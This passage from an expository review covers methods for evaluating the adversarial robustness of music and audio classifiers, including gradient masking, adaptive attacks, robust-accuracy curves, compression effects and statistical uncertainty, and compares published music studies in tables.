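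*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack still improves, and reports that at least ten random starting points have worked well. Hoedt and colleagues ran their emotion attack once per trained model because it always starts from a zero perturbation and gives the same result each time. A random start might have led to a more harmful perturbation.

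Evaluators should count a recording as robust only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does for images. If two attacks each fool 60 of 100 clips, each leaves an accuracy of 0.40. Together they may leave an accuracy anywhere from 0 to 0.40, depending on how many clips both attacks fool.

An attack's measured strength also depends on the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, with each attack scored by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined. On small photographs, one version of projected gradient descent scored 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another. The number of restarts and the choice of loss can cause such differences. The comparison also kept the best perturbation each attack found, whereas many libraries return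 the last one. Before trusting a failed attack on a defended model, an evaluator should confirm that the same code works on an undefended one.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust only because its gradients are uninformative. Some defences contain steps with missing or incorrect gradients, such as the counts in mutual proximity. Others use randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not apply to the next. In very long computations, gradients can shrink to almost nothing or become too large to use.

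They list five warning signs:

- A single step does more damage than many steps, although an iterative attack should be at least as strong.
- An attack without gradients does more damage than one with them, although a white-box attacker could use either.
- An attack with no limit leaves some accuracy, although it could replace the recording with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs within the limit that the gradient attack missed.
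- A much larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

Several music studies show such signs. The convolutional genre network kept an accuracy of 0.21 under an attack with practically no limit. In the study by Dettmer and colleagues, the largest filter limit let the attack multiply every band by zero. The network would then receive the same empty input for every recording and give the same answer each time, but neither the gradient attack nor random search found this filter reliably. For one network trained on musical instrument samples, the gradient attack was not significantly better than random search.

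The results for MAIA include a less clear case. On cover songs, its gradient-free version reduced the mean average precision to 0.594, while projected gradient descent, which uses gradients, reduced it to 0.619. But MAIA regenerates passages instead of adding noise as projected gradient descent does. The two gradient-free attacks that Liu and colleagues used as baselines were weaker, as expected, with scores of 0.682 and 0.639.

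These signs show that a search has failed, but not why. The image defence in the table above had no obvious mechanism for masking gradients, and its creators had mainly used poor settings. The absence of these signs does not prove robustness either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case. They were concerned with networks that add random noise internally.

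An evaluator can also check for gradient masking by computing perturbations on a similar undefended model and testing them on the defended one. If they succeed where the white-box attack fails, the white-box attack needs improvement.

### Attacking the defence itself

An attack should include the defence in its objective. Tramèr and colleagues tested a detector for adversarial speech. It transcribes a whole recording and, separately, its opening part, and flags the recording if the second transcription does not match the beginning of the first.

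The detector's creators had tried three attacks designed for it. These sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness, which suggested a mistake in the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a simpler version that minimised two losses together, one for the whole recording and one for its opening. To deal with a random cut-off point, it attacked openings of three different lengths at once. This attack fooled both the speech recogniser and the detector every time. Measured in 16-bit steps, the largest change to any sample had a median of 41 without the detector and 46 with it, an increase of about 1 dB.

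An attack that takes the defence into account should do better than one that ignores it. If it does not, the evaluator should suspect the attack. The tests of the defended recommender failed this check, because optimising mutual proximity promoted fewer songs than optimising the original distance.

If a defence uses randomness, the attack should average the gradient over several random draws at every step. The evaluator can also check the attack by temporarily fixing the randomness. If the attack still fails, it probably contains an error.

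An adversarially trained model needs to be tested with attacks that were not used in training, because it may have adapted to one search method. Hoedt et al. and Dettmer et al. each tested their trained models with essentially the same attack they had used in training. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack or a gradient-free search would make their results more convincing.

### Accuracy over a range of limits

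Let d(x) be the size of the smallest harmful perturbation that any attack found for recording x. It is zero if the model was already wrong and infinite if every attack failed. Robust accuracy at limit ε is then

ρ(ε) = share of recordings with d(x) > ε

Scionis and colleagues recommend plotting this share as a curve against ε. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, like Carlini and Wagner's, gives the whole curve in one run. Attacks may miss the smallest perturbation, so the true curve lies on or below the measured one.

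For music, the plot of accuracy against perturbation size can use signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as its horizontal axis. The curve should extend at least down to 0 dB, where the attacker can silence a recording x by adding the perturbation δ = −x. A classifier gives the same answer for all silent recordings of the same length, so if accuracy at 0 dB is higher than a single constant answer would achieve, the attack has failed to find perturbations that would lower it.

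The average SNR of successful attacks cannot replace this curve, because it leaves out the failures. In *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, successful perturbations averaged 39.0 dB across 2,206 songs without the defence. With the defence, the attack that optimised mutual proximity and perturbation energy averaged 42.9 dB across only 18 songs, which were probably the easiest to promote. Taken alone, the higher average would misleadingly suggest that the defence made the recommender easier to attack.

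The type of limit on the attack's changes also matters. According to Scionis and colleagues, a model that resists faint changes spread over the whole input may be much weaker against a few large ones. A music evaluation could therefore test short bursts as well as continuous faint noise.

Testing several limits doesn't have to be a large project. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper mainly about privacy, ran AutoAttack at several limits on 1,024 images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says it is standard practice to report accuracy with and without an attack, but warns that the results depend heavily on how the attack is set up.

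### Whether the perturbation survives in a file

Attacks usually modify floating-point audio samples in memory, whereas a service receives a file. Saving the audio at 16 bits rounds each sample to steps of about 0.00003, which hardly affects a perturbation of ε = 0.001.

Fainter perturbations can disappear when the audio is saved. If the original came from a 16-bit file, a change of less than half a step rounds back to the original value. On a quiet recording with an RMS level of 0.01, a perturbation at an SNR of 64 dB would have an RMS level of about 0.000006, well below half a step, so rounding would erase most of it. Saving also clips any samples that the attack pushed beyond −1 or 1.

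Compression and resampling can weaken an adversarial attack more. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, attacked five networks that recognise 41 kinds of sound, including cello and snare drum. They then processed the adversarial files in several ways and ran the networks on the results. The table shows averages over all networks and four attacks.

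| Processing | Clean files still labelled correctly | Adversarial files that kept their wrong label | Adversarial files restored to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbit/s | 100% | 91.6% | 8.3% |
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 99.9% | 83.7% | 15.7% |
| MP3, 48 kbit/s | 94.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% |
| Resampling to 20 kHz and back | 91.9% | 47.9% | 44.9% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz and back | 55.4% | 27.9% | 41.7% |
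| White noise, SNR 60 dB | 99.8% | 81.0% | 17.6% |
| White noise, SNR 40 dB | 97.9% | 31.7% | 63.7% |
| White noise, SNR 20 dB | 86.7% | 3.4% | 73.7% |
| Reverberation of a large hall | 82.9% | 4.1% | 67.1% |

Most perturbations survived MP3 at common bitrates, but added noise at 40 dB removed about two thirds of them with little effect on clean files. Whether a perturbation survives also depends on the frequencies the attack uses. Resampling to 20 kHz, which removes everything above 10 kHz, restored the correct label for about 97 per cent of adversarial files on a network that takes waveforms, but only 72 per cent on a similar network that takes mel spectrograms.

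These figures do not show that MP3 or noise is a good defence, because the attacks were not designed to survive any processing. An attacker could average the gradient over several processed versions of the recording. The perturbations were also very faint, with average SNRs between 50 and 56 dB, so an attacker could also make them stronger. An evaluation should therefore test the saved file first with the ordinary attack and then with one designed to survive the processing.

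### Controls and uncertainty

Comparing an attack with random noise at the same level shows whether the direction of the perturbation matters or only its loudness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests at least 10,000 random draws per example, which an evaluator could do for a small sample of recordings. The evaluation should also include ordinary edits of pitch, speed and loudness, because they can harm a model more than a weak adversarial attack does, as they did with Deezer's detector of AI-generated music.

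The test recordings should come from artists who do not appear in the training data, so that the evaluation does not reward a model for recognising artists.

For n independent recordings and a measured accuracy p, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error is

±1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

An accuracy of 0.10 on 200 clips has a margin of error of about 0.04. If the genre accuracy of 0.466 under MAIA comes from 290 clips, its margin of error is about 0.06, which is larger than the 0.046 gap between MAIA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Comparing the two attacks clip by clip could still detect a difference that small. If an attack fools all 200 clips, the true robust accuracy could be as high as 1.5 per cent.

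Clips by the same artist are not independent. With m clips per artist and a correlation r between them, the effective number of clips is

n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · r )

If clips by the same artist have a correlation of 0.2, 200 clips from 20 artists are equivalent to about 71 independent clips, and the margin of error for an accuracy of 0.10 grows to 0.07. Results also vary between training runs. Dettmer and colleagues trained five models for each combination of network and dataset and plotted 95 per cent confidence intervals.

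### Two results for the same cover song model

Two papers from the same group show how much the choice of attack matters. In both, CoverHunter, the cover song model, has a mean average precision of 0.845 without an attack. In the MAIA paper, the strongest attack reduces this to 0.488, a level at which the model still finds many covers. In the paper on the learned distance measure, Liu and colleagues report 0.021 for the same undefended model, which means it finds almost none.

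The lower figure is the worst result over a set of attacks, while the higher one comes from a single attack with at most ten iterations. Combining attacks can make a large difference. If three attacks each succeeded on 70 per cent of recordings, independently of one another, all three would fail on only 2.7 per cent. Looser limits on the size of the changes could also explain the gap. Liu and colleagues do not give the strength of the attacks in the set, and some of the changes may have been easy to hear.

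Comparing results across the two papers would be misleading. The undefended model scored 0.488 under MAIA but 0.021 under the wider set of attacks. The best defended version scored 0.535 under the wider set, which would look like only a slight improvement if compared with the undefended model's MAIA score. Ordinary adversarial training, at 0.315, would look worse than no defence in the same comparison.

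### Which music studies met the requirements

None of the studies in the table meets every requirement. The white-box attacks on the instrument classifier perturb the waveform and include a noise control, but they stop at the first success. Dettmer and colleagues cover a wide range of limits, but they attack mel spectrograms rather than waveforms. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* makes the most thorough attempt to attack a defence, although its search shows signs of failure.

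| Study | Gradients reach the waveform | Search | Attack takes the defence into account | Limits tested | Noise or other control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kereliuk and colleagues, genre | No, spectrogram with projection | Usually up to 100 rounds | Yes | Two | Filtering |
| Prinz and colleagues, instruments | Yes | Up to 500 iterations, stops at first success | No defence | Settings for two success targets | White noise |
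| *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* | Yes | Up to 500 iterations, one start | Yes, three attacks | One per attack | None reported |
| Hoedt and colleagues, emotion | Probably not | Up to 1,000 iterations, one start | Same method as in training | One | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues, MAIA | Unclear | Up to 10 iterations | No defence | Not stated | Gradient-free attacks |
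| Liu and colleagues, learned distance | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Liu, Meerza and colleagues, AI music detectors | For 2 of 11 detectors | 10 iterations | No defence | One combined result | Random noise and edits |
| Dettmer and colleagues, filters | No, mel spectrogram | One start, iterations not stated | Same method as in training | Wide range | Random search |
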